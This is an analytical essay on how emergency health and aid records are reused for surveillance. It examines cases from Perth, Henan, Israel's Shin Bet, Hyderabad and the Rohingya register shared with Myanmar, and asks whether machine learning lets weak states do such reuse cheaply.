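# Emergency data, weak states and AI: how health and aid records become tools of surveillance

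## Emergency data and what it takes to reuse it

In epidemics, refugee crises and economic shocks, governments and aid agencies quickly collect personal data from very large numbers of people, and police forces, armies and intelligence services sometimes use it afterwards. In 2018 the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, and the government of Bangladesh began registering Rohingya refugees, members of a minority who had fled atrocities in Myanmar, for a card that gave them access to food and health care. Human Rights Watch found in *UN Shared Rohingya Data Without Informed Consent* (2021) that Bangladesh sent Myanmar's government at least 830,000 Rohingya names, with thumbprints and other details, between 2018 and 2021 so that Myanmar could decide whom to let back in. From 2019 onwards, the data came from this register. UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said it had obtained consent, but 23 of the 24 refugees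 Human Rights Watch interviewed had believed they were registering only for aid and a head count.

Human Rights Watch describes no use of artificial intelligence in that case. Machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, raises the further question of whether a state with few trained staff and weak courts can now do cheaply what used to take a competent bureaucracy.

### The terms

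Emergency collection is the gathering of personal data under the pressure of a health, refugee or welfare crisis, usually with fewer safeguards than in normal times. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, Australian states had people log their visits to venues by phone so that health staff could reach them after an outbreak. Afroogh, Esmalian and colleagues (2021), in *Tracing app technology*, reviewed 97 papers on contact-tracing apps and found that these rules recur: make the system temporary, collect only the necessary minimum, let people refuse, set up independent oversight, and do not turn the tool into a new means of state surveillance. Each of these is easy to postpone in an emergency. UNHCR staff told Human Rights Watch that they had not carried out a "full-fledged" data protection assessment before the Rohingya registration, although the agency's policy requires one.

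Like emergency data, a census records every individual. But *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2016), a history of how states came to count their people, lists what sets the modern census apart: a body with legal authority runs it at regular intervals and publishes summary statistics instead of the raw entries.

Repurposing data means using it for a purpose other than the one its collectors gave at the time. *Police seize on COVID-19 tech to expand global surveillance*, an Associated Press investigation by Burke, Federman and colleagues (2022), reports that after someone shot dead a biker gang boss at a Perth speedway in December 2020, police obtained the check-in records of 2,439 race fans, although the state's premier had promised that only contact tracers would see such data. It also reports that in 2020 Israel's government lent contact tracers a phone-tracking system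 that the Shin Bet, its internal security agency, used to follow militants. In 2021 the agency used the system to text threats to people it suspected of violence around the Al-Aqsa Mosque, some of whom merely worked nearby. The Israeli case may be alarming on other grounds, but it is the reverse of repurposing health data, because the system was a security tool before it was used for health.

Many writers call repurposing "function creep". In *The concept of function creep*, the legal scholar Koops (2021) observed that hundreds of publications a year used the phrase but none had analysed it. Koops proposed defining it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". On this account, each small extension seems to continue what the system already does, but together they produce a different system that nobody openly debated. An army's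 overnight seizure of an aid register is also repurposing, but it does not fit this definition because the change is obvious.

Lasting surveillance is the monitoring of identifiable people that continues after the emergency has ended. An example would be a police unit that still searches a quarantine list two years after the last patient recovered. The Perth search doesn't qualify, because detectives consulted the records for one murder. John Scott-Railton of Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group, told the Associated Press that any new state power to monitor people has "a long tail and is a ratcheting system" and is very unlikely to go away. This is too strong as a general rule, because governments can drop tools that prove useless. Australia cancelled its national tracing app, COVIDSafe, in 2022 after it had found only two cases that other methods would have missed.

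State capacity is a state's ability to carry out its decisions. Lindvall and Teorell (2016), in *State Capacity as Power*, define it as the strength of the causal relationship between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it intends. In work with Brambor, they add that some resources make a policy more likely to produce its intended outcome. They consider reliable information the most important of these resources, and hard to get because someone has to reach the village to collect it. An emergency register adds to these resources all at once, and outsiders may pay for the register.

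Taxation illustrates state capacity because the state must find people, keep records on them, trust its collectors and enforce payment. Capacity differs from what the sociologist Michael Mann called despotic power, the range of things rulers may do without negotiating with anyone. A ruler who can order any arrest but has no list of addresses has plenty of despotic power and little capacity. Hanson and Sigman (2021), in *Leviathan's Latent Dimensions*, distinguish the two and divide capacity into raising revenue, using force and administering. They cite a finding that large militaries are equally common in states with weak and strong administration, so a low-capacity state may still have a formidable army. In their own estimates, however, the three abilities tend to rise and fall together, so although some governments have many soldiers and few clerks, they are not typical of weak states.

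### Six steps from a register to an arrest

A register is a list of named people, such as aid recipients, refugees or patients, with their details. To turn one into a policing tool, a security service has to obtain it, digitise it, link it to other lists, identify a person from it, rank or flag the people on it, and send someone to act.

Obtaining a register takes authority more than skill, such as a court order, an agreement between ministries, or soldiers at the office door. Digitising it used to require typists who could read the local script and a way to catch their mistakes. This is a serious requirement where much government information is still on paper, incomplete or scattered across agencies, as the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) describes.

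Linking records used to take a lot of skilled labour. Record linkage means deciding which entries in different lists refer to the same person. If both lists carry the same identity number, a clerk with a spreadsheet can do it. Without one, every entry in one list is a possible match for every entry in the other, so two lists of 100,000 people yield ten billion pairs. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) describes the usual method. Staff first break each record into the same fields (given name, surname, street, year of birth). Then they sort records into blocks, for instance by sex and birth year, and compare only within a block. A hundred equal blocks reduce the ten billion pairs to a hundred million, but staff will miss matches for anyone whose birth year was mistyped.

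The next step is to set a rule for what counts as a match. The rule may require agreement on every field, agreement on all but one or two, or names that differ by only a few letters. "Mohammed" and "Muhammad" are two substitutions apart. Binette and Steorts recommend counting letter differences in this way for westernised words, so the method may be less reliable in countries where officials spell the same name in several ways.

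People then have to check the results. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (2024) reports that clerks at Statistics Canada inspect a sample of pairs by eye, and that two or more may look at the same pair. *Designing Ambiguity-Aware Clerical Review* (2026) still treats this checking as the practical standard for judging a linkage, but calls it "extremely resource-intensive" and says that reviewing every pair in a large job is infeasible. A government willing to accuse the wrong people can skip the checking, which reduces the work of reuse without any advance in software.

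Identifying a person means starting from a face, a fingerprint or an iris and finding the name. A one-to-many search compares that sample with every entry in a database, while the check at an aid counter compares the person only with the record on their own card. A police inspector in Hyderabad, India, told the Associated Press that officers who suspect someone take fingerprints or scan the face, and an app on a tablet looks for a criminal record. False matches become more likely as the database grows. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, a card check will almost never produce a false match, but a search through a million entries will produce ten on average. Before computers, fingerprint examiners and witnesses looking through photograph albums identified people. Wealthier police forces automated fingerprint searches long before the present wave of machine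 learning.

Ranking or flagging means deciding who on the list deserves attention. This used to depend on informers, analysts and local officials who knew the families, or on a crude rule such as "everyone from this district". Call detail records, which are phone companies' logs of who contacted whom, when and through which mast, can replace some of that knowledge. They leave out the content of calls and messages, but because the company knows where its masts are, they also show roughly where a phone has been. An analyst can trace one number through the logs by hand, but not a million. A phone also doesn't always correspond to one person. Sapiezynski, Pruessing and Sekara (2020), in *The Fallibility of Contact-Tracing Apps*, quote the anthropologist Susan Erikson on Sierra Leone, where people lend and trade phones and a whole rural neighbourhood may share one.

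Sending someone to act on the data takes officers, vehicles, fuel and a road. Software can identify the right house, but officers still have to travel there. Checkpoints, like those in Myanmar where officers consult a database, avoid this journey because people come to them.

### The argument and two objections

The worry about weak states rests on four premises:

1. Emergencies create data that would not otherwise exist.
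2. Weak states used to lack the staff to exploit such data.
3. Machine learning does that staff's work cheaply.
4. Weak states also lack the courts and regulators to stop it.

The argument depends on all four conditions. If they hold, states that were once too disorganised to misuse an aid register become able to do so, with little to stop them.

The evidence that emergencies create new data is fairly strong. In the Rohingya case, an evaluation for UNHCR noted that Bangladesh's own first registration lacked the detail on family and place of origin that Myanmar's checks would need. There is also good evidence of a staff shortage. The World Bank finds that governments usually lack the expertise to build AI applications themselves, in addition to the problems of paper files and scattered records.

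The argument depends mainly on the claim about cost, which general statements do not settle. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) credits AI with a "dramatic reduction in the cost and labor" of surveillance, and *AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's 2026 report, argues that AI makes surveillance cheap and scalable. Neither estimates the cost of each of the six steps. Some individual results are striking. In Brazil, a system that turns scanned court papers into readable text cut the time needed to decide whether a case qualified for appeal to the Supreme Federal Court from 40 minutes to five seconds. But the World Bank also reports that many AI projects never get past a small pilot, and that governments most need people who can judge a vendor's claims and connect official data to the tools safely. Weak states have too few people with these skills.

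The World Bank says many developing countries already have modern privacy laws but cannot afford to enforce them. There are exceptions, such as Senegal, where the data protection commission blocked employers from monitoring staff with facial recognition. The Bank also warns that developing countries often lack the institutions to prevent function creep, but its example is Israel, a strong state where phone tracking moved from security to health. The Perth case also comes from a strong state. So the evidence that weak institutions make repurposing more likely is weaker than people's confidence in the claim suggests.

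Reusing emergency data does not always require machine learning. Detectives in Perth read a list. Binette and Steorts report that the most commonly used linkage methods in practice are still series of simple rules. Where an aid card, a phone contract and a tax file share one identity number, an ordinary database look-up will join them. Machine learning should matter most where records are messy, with handwritten forms, names spelled five ways or faces with no name attached. It should add less as records become tidier, which is the trend. The World Bank advises governments to digitise old files and connect them across agencies through digital identity systems. That is sensible advice for delivering services, but it also removes much of the protection people had when their records sat on separate lists that were hard to join.

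The other objection is that weak states could always borrow the staff and skills they lacked. UNHCR brought its own staff to the registration in Bangladesh. The World Bank calls procurement the main route by which AI enters government services, and its chapter reports that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import surveillance technology, especially after unrest. Strong states buy outside help too. The US health department signed two contracts worth $24.9 million with the data company Palantir in 2020. If foreign engineers can run the whole system, a shortage of local clerks was never much of a barrier. But a team of analysts is expensive and has to stay in the country, while software that replaces them is cheaper to supply to additional ministries. The objection therefore holds where vendors or donors send people, but where vendors sell software, outside help supports the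 argument that AI lowers the cost of surveillance.

### What counts as a limit that held

A limit held if a rule or design prevented reuse of the data when someone tried to reuse it or had a real opportunity to. Most privacy rules have never been tested in this way, because nobody is known to have tried to get around them. The Western Australian premier's promise was tested and failed. Queensland and Victoria tightened police access to check-in data after their police had asked for it, and those stricter rules will be tested once someone asks again.

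COVIDSafe is harder to judge. Australian intelligence agencies collected some of the app's data "incidentally", and the official who oversees them found no evidence that they had decrypted, accessed or used it. If they left the data alone, it is unclear whether encryption, law or lack of interest was the reason, and only encryption or law would count as a limit on reuse. A shortage of typists to digitise records would not count either, though it may have protected more people than any statute. Much of the fear about machine learning is that it will remove this accidental protection.

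No single kind of evidence reaches from the first premise to the last.

| Kind of evidence | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Documented cases | That reuse happened, and by which steps | How common it is, and whether AI made the difference |
| Tests and prices | Which steps software does more cheaply than clerks | Whether a weak state can buy the software and keep it running |
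| Field experiments | How well a model scores people from real records in a poor country | What a security service would do with the scores |
| Systems in use | That a state runs such a tool, and sometimes who supplied it | Whether emergency data feeds it |
| Statistical studies | Whether AI surveillance and repression go together across many countries | Which data and which step lie behind the pattern |
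| Legal records | Whether a rule faced a challenge, and who won | What agencies did without telling a court |
| Privacy engineering | What a design makes impossible or expensive | Whether a government will choose it, and keep it |

Documented cases are also biased towards countries where reuse is easier to uncover, and collecting more cases would not correct this. The Associated Press reporters worked from procurement papers, court filings, interviews and documents that campaigners had obtained under freedom of information law, much of it from Israel, India, Australia and the United States. Such evidence is hardest to find where courts, regulators and newspapers are weakest, which is also where reuse should be most common if the argument is right. The short list of known cases from weak states could therefore mean either that these states seldom reuse emergency data or that they do it often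 and nobody can find out.

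## Documented cases: epidemic data used by police and security services

The Associated Press investigation of December 2022 is the main source on how police and security services used pandemic systems. For more than a year, Burke and colleagues interviewed people and read thousands of documents, looking for technology that governments had introduced to fight COVID-19 and then used for other purposes.

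The cases differ in what the authorities reused. Detectives in Perth reused data, while officials in the Chinese province of Henan reused an app that could stop a person from travelling. Israel used phone tracking first for security, then for health, then for security again. Police in the Indian city of Hyderabad mostly continued their practice of photographing the faces of people they stopped in the street.

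### Perth's check-in records

The records that detectives obtained after the speedway murder held every spectator's name, phone number and arrival time. For an investigator, a typed list of possible witnesses in order of arrival is close to ideal. Of the six steps from a register to an arrest, only the first took any effort, and police authority was enough for it, with no machine learning involved.

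It isn't clear that the police needed the list either. According to Burke and colleagues, they solved the murder by matching footprints, tracking phones and, in the end, getting a confession. Western Australia's police did not answer the reporters' questions, so the report does not include their defence. They might have said that a murder is serious and that a witness list is a mild intrusion. But people who expect the police to read their check-ins may stop checking in, which would damage the tracing system for everyone.

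Police in Queensland and Victoria sought check-in data before lawmakers restricted their access, and would not tell reporters why they wanted it. Singapore changed its law after a similar dispute over its TraceTogether app. Lawmakers in all three places could respond only because they had learned that police were seeking the data.

### Henan's health codes

During the pandemic, most Chinese cities required people to use a phone app that showed a coloured code based on phone-company data and PCR test results. A green code let its holder board a train or, in some cities, enter a supermarket, while a red code meant quarantine.

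In June 2022, customers of a group of banks in Henan, who had complained for months that they could not access their online accounts, planned a protest at the banking commission in Zhengzhou. Local media reported that a police investigation into the parent bank's stockholders had made 40 billion yuan inaccessible. One customer, Xu Zhihao, tested negative in his home city of Tianjin, uploaded his itinerary to get a Henan health code and took the train. When he scanned the code at Zhengzhou station, it turned red at once. A station employee called security, and police took him to a basement, where three others who had also come about their money joined him. Other people told Xu in a group chat that the same thing had happened to them at the airport and on the highway.

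A government inquiry later found that 1,317 people had received red codes, many of whom had planned to protest. This is strong evidence because the count comes from the state. Neither the Henan government nor the National Health Commission replied to the reporters.

The officials made more use of the app itself than of the health data in it. Xu was healthy, and the police learned nothing about his health from the app, but it still stopped him. His itinerary may have helped by showing that he was on his way. Burke and colleagues do not explain how officials knew who the depositors were, but a list of bank customers with their identity numbers would have been enough, and an ordinary database could have matched it to the codes. None of this would have needed machine learning, but it did require an app that nearly everyone had to carry and staff at every station gate to check it. Most weak states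 have neither. As at Myanmar's checkpoints, the system meant that officers did not have to go to the target's home.

A second Chinese case is less certain. Yang Jiahao, a former wealth manager in Guangzhou, bought a train ticket to Beijing to lodge complaints with the central government. The night before, he had dinner with a woman he described as a handler, someone state security hires to watch potential troublemakers. The next morning the city reported an infection less than a kilometre from the restaurant. Under city rules, Yang's health code should have turned yellow, which would have meant a few more tests. It turned red although he had tested negative, and he had to quarantine behind a door with a paper seal. Yang's own account is the only evidence of a political motive, and because there was a real infection nearby, the red code may have been a mistake.

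Procurement papers suggest a broader repurposing of health data. In February 2022, police in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang sought to upgrade their local health code so that they could search the PCR results of anyone in China in real time. A company with a government-owned parent won the contract without competition. The papers don't show whether or how the police used the upgrade.

Documents from the United States need the same caution. They show that federal officials considered adding identifiable patient data from places such as jails, shelters and detox facilities to their pandemic systems. A spokesman said the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which now runs the platform, does not use such individual-level information.

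### The Shin Bet's phone tracking

In *The Collapsed Bridge Loan*, the legal scholar Amir Cahane (2021) describes the Shin Bet database behind Israel's contact tracing. The database, known as the Tool, holds nearly two decades of records of the country's communications, but not their content. The law requires phone companies to supply the records, and they stream location data to the agency continuously. Unlike a tracing app, the Tool covers every mobile phone, including the most basic models, with nothing to install. The public learned of it only in 2020, from a newspaper exposé that followed its use for contact tracing.

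To trace an infection, the health ministry sent a patient's identity details to the Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service. The agency sent back the patient's locations over the previous 14 days and a list of people who had been close by, with times and places. Neither Cahane nor the Associated Press reports that the Shin Bet used this data against patients, and the agency had no authority to enforce quarantines.

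The agency started tracing around 8 March 2020 without any legal basis, Israel's state comptroller later determined. The government issued emergency regulations on 17 March, and the Library of Congress (2020) lists two government decisions that replaced them by the end of the month and extended the power to 30 April. The Supreme Court then ruled that the outbreak was a severe and imminent enough danger to justify the first authorisation, but that tracing after 30 April needed an act of parliament, according to a summary in Versa, an English-language collection of Israeli rulings.

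Israel's parliament passed a law in July 2020 that allowed tracking only while the country had more than 200 new cases a day. According to *The legality of using surveillance technology*, by Israel's mission in Geneva, each authorisation lasted at most 21 days and needed a parliamentary committee's approval. On 1 March 2021, six of seven judges nevertheless found the power too broad. They let the law stand but limited the tracking to infected people who refused to cooperate with human contact tracers.

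Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had argued that the pandemic justified the loss of privacy. Israel's Supreme Court judges feared that the spying could become permanent and thought human tracers were more effective, as NPR's *Israel's Supreme Court Ends Spy Agency Cellphone Tracking Of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) reported. The Times of Israel's *Attorney general defends use of surveillance tech against Palestinian protesters* mentions studies that found the phone-tracking tool largely ineffective at identifying people with the virus.

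The law expired in July 2021, but the government brought the tracking back that November for carriers of the new omicron variant, under emergency regulations that ran for five days. The court accepted the regulations because they were so short and narrow. On the day of the ruling, the government announced it would not renew them. Officials gave professional reasons, but Cahane thinks a cross-party group of members of parliament had deterred the government.

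These limits applied to the health use, while the Tool's original use continued. In May 2021, about ten weeks after the court had restricted the tracing, hundreds of Palestinian residents of Jerusalem and Arab citizens of Israel received the threatening texts about Al-Aqsa. *Threatening Messages from the Shin Bet to Arab Citizens and Residents* (2024), by the Association for Civil Rights in Israel, argues that the agency must have filtered the people near the mosque by national identity as well as location. No Jewish Israeli in the area is known to have received one. A database query could produce such a list without machine learning, but it couldn't show who had thrown a stone. One recipient was serving coffee in a market full of police cameras, which would probably have identified him if he had taken part.

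The Shin Bet had the phone records long before COVID-19 and could have sent the same texts without the pandemic, so the case is weak evidence that emergencies create new powers. The pandemic may still have made it seem more normal for a spy agency to track the whole population. The case is more useful as evidence that courts can restrict an emergency use of a surveillance system while leaving the system in place.

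*Israeli security agency defends use of threatening messages* (Federman, 2023) reports that the agency admitted in court to "several specific flaws" in how it had sent the texts and said it had updated its guidelines, but called the Tool "proportionate, balanced and most reasonable". The attorney general had already upheld the Tool's continued use in February 2022. ACRI and Adalah, a legal centre for Israel's Arab minority, petitioned the Supreme Court that August. The state replied that the agency's legal powers to question suspects and investigate to prevent threats covered the texts. At a hearing on 28 March 2024, the judges suggested that the petitioners withdraw, since the state had given an assurance that it had learned lessons about the method and content of the messages. The judges dismissed the case on 2 April without issuing an order against such messages.

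ACRI's *The Shin Bet is Surveilling Journalists and Their Sources* (2026) describes a July 2026 report by Israel's Channel 12 that the Shin Bet uses communications data to monitor journalists, especially critics of the government. ACRI demanded that the agency stop. The Shin Bet denies the monitoring, according to The Seventh Eye, an Israeli magazine about the media. Neither account links the alleged monitoring to the pandemic.

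### Mask patrols in Hyderabad

Machine learning clearly matters in only one of the four cases, the enforcement of mask rules in India. In early 2020 Indian governments told local police to enforce these rules, with fines in some places of up to $25, as much as 12 days' pay for some labourers. In May 2020 the police chief of Telangana, the state that includes Hyderabad, announced software that searched camera footage for people without masks. Officers on the street also photographed offenders with tablets and recorded their names and phone numbers. The tablets could take an ordinary picture or compare a face with a database of criminals (a one-to-many search).

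On 19 May 2021, police officers stopped S. Q. Masood, a social activist, as he rode home through a mainly Muslim part of the city and told him to take off his mask for a photograph. He refused, and they photographed him with it on. ID Tech Wire's *Indian Court Asks Police to Account for Facial Recognition Privacy Violations* reports that he wrote to the police commissioner the next day to ask how the police would use and store the picture, and got no answer. He then sued. Context's *In India's surveillance hotspot, facial recognition taken to court* summarises his claim that face recognition in Telangana is unconstitutional, unnecessary and disproportionate, and lacks safeguards against misuse.

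JURIST's *India court directs government to reply to policing and facial recognition technology* (2022) reported in January 2022 that the Telangana High Court had called on the state government to respond. The police denied scanning Masood's picture against any database and said they used face recognition only to investigate crimes. But local officers showed Associated Press reporters how the app on their tablets compares a person's photograph with the criminal database. The demonstration proves that officers could run such a search in the street, but not that they ran one on Masood.

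Jha (2023), in *Hyderabad Police justify facial recognition surveillance, top cop denies using it*, reports that the city's police commissioner told the court that the systems were entirely legal and that the police did not use them covertly. More than five years after the stop, there is still no sign of a judgment, and the delay has left the police free to carry on.

The case does not prove that police repurposed emergency data. Masood went to court to find out whether photographs of people without masks ended up in the criminal database, and nobody has shown that they did. But the pandemic gave the police a reason to stop almost anyone and photograph them, at a time when they already had the software to search for faces.

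In August 2026, India's Supreme Court agreed to hear a member of parliament's challenge to the use of face recognition at a student protest in Delhi, together with earlier petitions (The Hitavada, *SC agrees to hear plea against Police's use of 'facial recognition'*, 2026). The Delhi police replied that their tool picks out only people with criminal records (Jain, *Facial Recognition Tool Only Captures Persons Having Criminal Records At Protests*, 2026). But the software has to examine a face before it can tell whether the person has a record, so it also examines people without one. Although the Delhi case has no link to the pandemic, a ruling could decide what police elsewhere may do. As of July 2026, India still had no dedicated law on face recognition (Kava and Karunakaran, *Explained*).

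### Pakistan, Ecuador and the shortage of proof

None of these four governments is clearly low-capacity. India comes closest because its legal safeguards were weak, but Hyderabad's police commissioner told the Associated Press that the city had spent hundreds of millions of dollars in recent years on patrol vehicles, cameras and software. The evidence on weaker states is mostly warnings rather than documented cases.

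Many of the warnings come from Freedom House, a US-based rights group that examined 65 countries in its 2020 report on internet freedom. Germany's federal agency for civic education, bpb (2020), shared an article online that summarises the findings. In Pakistan, the intelligence service turned an anti-terrorism system into a virus-tracking platform, the same move from security to health as in Israel. The article also mentions reports that agents tapped hospital phone lines to hear whether patients' families and friends admitted to symptoms. If true, this was serious surveillance of sick people, but its stated purpose was to find infections. The reports do not show that Pakistan's police later used the data for anything else.

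Ecuador built a platform that combined data from a COVID-19 app with surveillance footage and location data from satellites and phones. Because the records were already digital and in one place, they would have been much easier to reuse. Freedom House found little information on how the authorities stored the data or who could see it, which is a good reason to worry about the platform but does not show that a security service searched it.

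Ghana's order that phone companies hand over customer data and South Africa's contact-tracing database are better documented because both left legal records.

Some countries automated the policing of quarantine. Russia's app could reach a user's location and call records and asked for selfies at intervals. It led to fines for people who had slept through a request, and it sometimes confused identical twins. Poland's prime minister promoted his country's app by saying that "the police won't have to monitor the places of quarantine". *A Survey of Requirements for COVID-19 Mitigation Strategies* (Jamroga, Mestel and colleagues, 2020) collected the remark from press reports. These apps did what their governments had announced, so they are not examples of repurposing. But they reduce the need for officers, because a selfie replaces an officer's visit, and a state with few officers would benefit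 most from that.

The Associated Press documented police or security services using epidemic data or tools for purposes unrelated to disease in only a few countries, while dozens had digital tracking systems. Jamroga and colleagues cite a June 2020 count that found contact-tracing apps in 28 countries and other digital tracking in 35. Freedom House, which used a different sample and a broader definition of digital tracing, found it in 54 of 65 countries. It also concluded that at least 30 governments were using the pandemic to expand other mass surveillance.

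### Little reuse or little reporting

Cases are probably scarce partly because epidemic data was seldom reused and partly because reuse was seldom reported. Weak states may seldom have reused the data because they couldn't, or had no need to. Officials in Henan relied on an app that people could hardly travel without, and the Shin Bet relied on nearly twenty years of phone records that companies had to supply by law. Where neighbours share a phone, as in rural Sierra Leone, even complete records might not identify the right person.

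Governments also had simpler ways to silence people than searching contact-tracing databases. Freedom House found that authorities in at least 45 countries arrested or charged people for what they had said online about the pandemic.

Some reuse may also have gone unreported. In three of the four cases, the authorities made little effort to hide what they were doing. People in Henan saw their codes turn red, the recipients in Jerusalem had the threats on their phones, and Hyderabad's police posted pictures of their face scans on Twitter. In the fourth case, in Perth, officers quietly read a list, and the people on it had no way of noticing.

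Perth's method is also the easiest to copy. It takes only a list and a police request, and it leaves little trace except perhaps a letter or a log entry. If police in poor countries reused epidemic records, they most likely did it this way. The lack of reported cases is weaker evidence against this kind of reuse than against elaborate systems like Henan's, which thousands of people would have noticed.

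Cases in which outsiders also hold the records could help to distinguish between the two explanations. A health ministry's patient list may never leave the ministry, so only two people may know that a police officer asked for it. Refugee and food-aid registers usually involve foreign agencies, which keep their own files and commission evaluations. Their staff also sometimes talk to investigators, as UNHCR's staff did about Bangladesh.

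## Documented cases: refugee, food-aid and welfare registers that changed hands

In every case below except Venezuela's welfare card, records or equipment passed from an aid agency to a government or armed movement, or from a fallen government to its enemies. Hardly any of this required machine learning. The most advanced tool involved was software that matches fingerprints or irises.

### Consent in the Rohingya camps

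Bangladesh had already agreed to send refugees' details to Myanmar when it began registering them jointly with UNHCR. In November 2017 the two governments signed a repatriation agreement under which Bangladesh would vet refugees and Myanmar would then decide who was eligible to return. Bangladesh's own registration was not detailed enough for this. UNHCR signed a data-sharing agreement with Bangladesh in January 2018, and the joint registration started that June. Staff recorded each family's members, place of origin and relatives abroad, and took photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. Everyone over 12 then received the aid card, called a Smart Card.

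According to UNHCR's *Statement on refugee registration and data collection in Bangladesh* (2021), staff asked each family separately whether aid partners in Bangladesh could see its data and whether Bangladesh could send the data to Myanmar. The agency said staff had confirmed each family's consent at least twice before taking a signature, and that families who refused to share data with Myanmar got the same aid as everyone else.

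Most of the 24 refugees whom Human Rights Watch interviewed in 2020 and 2021 did not remember being asked whether their data could be shared with Myanmar. They said they had signed nothing and that an officer had typed their answers into a computer. They left with a printed receipt in English that had a box marked "yes" or "no" for data sharing. One man read his receipt back at his tent and found that someone had ticked "yes" without asking him. Only three of the 24 could read English, so others may have had the same tick without knowing it. One refugee did remember the question, but he said he could not refuse because he needed the card.

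These interviews are good evidence that consent failed for some people, but they cannot show how many. By 2021 Myanmar had cleared about 42,000 people for return, roughly one in twenty of the names it had received. Because 21 of the 24 interviewees were among those cleared, they were clearly not a cross-section of the camps. Only 12 of the 21 were on lists from 2019, which drew on UNHCR's data. For the other nine, Bangladesh may have used its own earlier registration. UNHCR could have helped to settle how common the problem was by publishing the number who refused. It said only that the vast majority had agreed, and conceded that a fuller explanation might have helped in some cases.

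UNHCR's public statements made the confusion worse. In September 2018 one of its registration officers told listeners to a Rohingya radio show that the card had no connection with repatriation, but added that Bangladesh would tell Myanmar who people were and which village they came from. That November, after refugees protested against the registration, an official told Reuters that it was "not linked to repatriation". UNHCR later said Reuters had quoted the official selectively.

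The transfer was repurposing if most families heard only about food and a head count when they gave their data, but not if staff did ask every family about Myanmar, because the refugees had then heard of both aims. In either case the second use was planned from the start, unlike in Perth, where the police thought of using the check-in records only after a murder. The transfer also conflicted with UNHCR guidance, under which staff should not share information on individual cases with the country a refugee has fled.

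Radio Free Asia's *Rights Group* recounts Bangladesh's two failed attempts to start returns, in November 2018 and August 2019. An aid worker told Human Rights Watch that in 2018 she saw camp leaders try to force families onto buses and give up. All 21 cleared refugees had left their huts and hidden in other camps. One of them learned that Myanmar also had his name on a list of suspected members of an armed group, and he feared his clearance was a trap. UNHCR said in 2021 that its monitoring had found no harm to any refugee from the data-sharing, but that finding seems to leave out the fear that drove people into hiding.

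By the end of July 2026, Myanmar had checked 426,545 of the 828,824 people on Bangladesh's list, according to ABC News' *Myanmar says over 300,000 Rohingya refugees verified for repatriation* (2026). It accepted 308,797 as former residents of Rakhine, the state they had fled, and could not verify 113,507. It accused the other 4,241 of involvement in terrorism. This is probably the same list as the earlier one of 830,000 people, since the totals are so close, and much of that list came from the UNHCR register. If so, data that refugees gave to get food aid has helped a military-backed government draw up a list of more than 4,000 suspects.

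Checking half the list took Myanmar about eight years. A shortage of clerks, the war in Rakhine or reluctance to take anyone back may explain the pace. Machine learning could still speed up the messy work of matching names recorded in a Bangladeshi camp to village records in Myanmar, although there is no sign that Myanmar has used it.

### From refugee card to passport check

Refusing to register became even harder for a smaller group of Rohingya whose families had lived in two older camps since the early 1990s. In May 2023 UNHCR announced a compulsory update of their fingerprint, iris and face records, as Biometric Update's *UNHCR biometric verification standoff leaves 400 refugee families off food aid list* reports. About 300 to 400 families refused and lost their food rations and cooking fuel. UNHCR confirmed in a letter dated 17 March 2025 that nobody without biometric registration could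 receive humanitarian assistance, according to The Diplomat's *UNHCR Defends Biometric Enrollment Push for Rohingya Refugees* (2025).

The families feared that Bangladesh or Myanmar would obtain their data. They also objected that the new cards left out the word "Rohingya". UNHCR said the families could still use clinics and schools, but a representative of the families told The Diplomat that clinics had turned people away for showing old documents. UNHCR's 2015 data protection policy requires consent to be "freely given", and it is hard to see how a family that depends on rations can give it freely. UNHCR's *Annual Results Report 2025 Bangladesh* (2026) describes more than a million refugees as heavily dependent on aid.

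UNHCR answered that biometrics prevent fraud and maintain donors' confidence as budgets shrink. It also told Biometric Update that it does not share Rohingya biometric data with Myanmar. That may be literally true, because Bangladesh sent the data. But UNHCR had already acknowledged that the lists from 2019 onwards contained thumbprint images from the joint registration. It called the images "analog" because they were not digital files, but anyone with a scanner can digitize them.

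UNHCR and Bangladesh planned a wider data exchange for 2026. UNHCR's *Privacy Notice* bases the processing on the agency's mandate, public order and security, and a 2025 Bangladeshi data protection ordinance, rather than on consent. This is more candid than a consent box that people couldn't safely refuse to tick, but it leaves refugees even less choice. According to UNHCR's *Frequently Asked Questions on Improved Data Processing Modalities*, anyone who refuses may lose their registration and, with it, their aid.

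Under the plan, seven government bodies can consult refugees' basic details, photographs and fingerprints through a new database built by the state's computer agency. These bodies include the home and foreign ministries, the passport department, the Election Commission and the telecoms regulator. Data may go to Myanmar only if UNHCR judges conditions suitable for return and the refugee has made an informed decision to go back. The written rule is much stricter than a single "yes" in 2018, but once the foreign ministry can read the records, it depends on the government's assurance that it won't pass them on.

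The Election Commission wanted the data to keep refugees off the voter roll. Despite an agreement in March 2025, UNHCR had not given it access by that August, according to *EC still unable to access 'Rohingya database'* (2025). A Bengali-language report, Risingbd's *রোহিঙ্গা তথ্য যাচাইয়ে ‘ডাটাবেজ নয়, এপিআই’ চায় ইসি*, attributes the original plan's failure to uncertainty over whether the Commission or the technology ministry would control the data. By June 2026 the Commission was asking only to query the database, not to hold a copy. A dispute between offices helped delay the reuse for more than a year, an accidental protection that a better-organised state would not provide.

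The government has since connected the register to the national identity card server. Prothom Alo's *Bangladeshi Mizanur faces passport complications after registering at refugee camp for relief* describes the case of Mizanur Rahman, a 21-year-old Bangladeshi who applied for a passport in early July to work in Saudi Arabia. The passport office took his fingerprints, found him in the refugee database and suspended his application. His father had sheltered three refugee families in 2017 and put his own family on the relief list. Officials now have about 1,000 requests from people who want their names removed.

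The newspaper's findings partly support UNHCR's worry about fraud. Of about 500 Bangladeshi families living in two camp areas, at least 420 were on the refugee register, and some camp leaders and registration workers had taken bribes to add people. Biometrics did not stop this, because fingerprints can show that someone has registered twice but not that a person registering for the first time is a refugee.

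Bangladesh now uses a relief list from 2017 to help decide who may travel, and some of the people it identifies were children when their parents registered them. A government has a legitimate interest in who votes and who holds its passports, and nobody has reported that Bangladesh's police use the link between the databases against critics. The case fits Koops's account of function creep better than the transfer to Myanmar does, because each extension looks like ordinary administration. Connecting two databases and running a fingerprint search takes competent engineers but no recent advance in AI.

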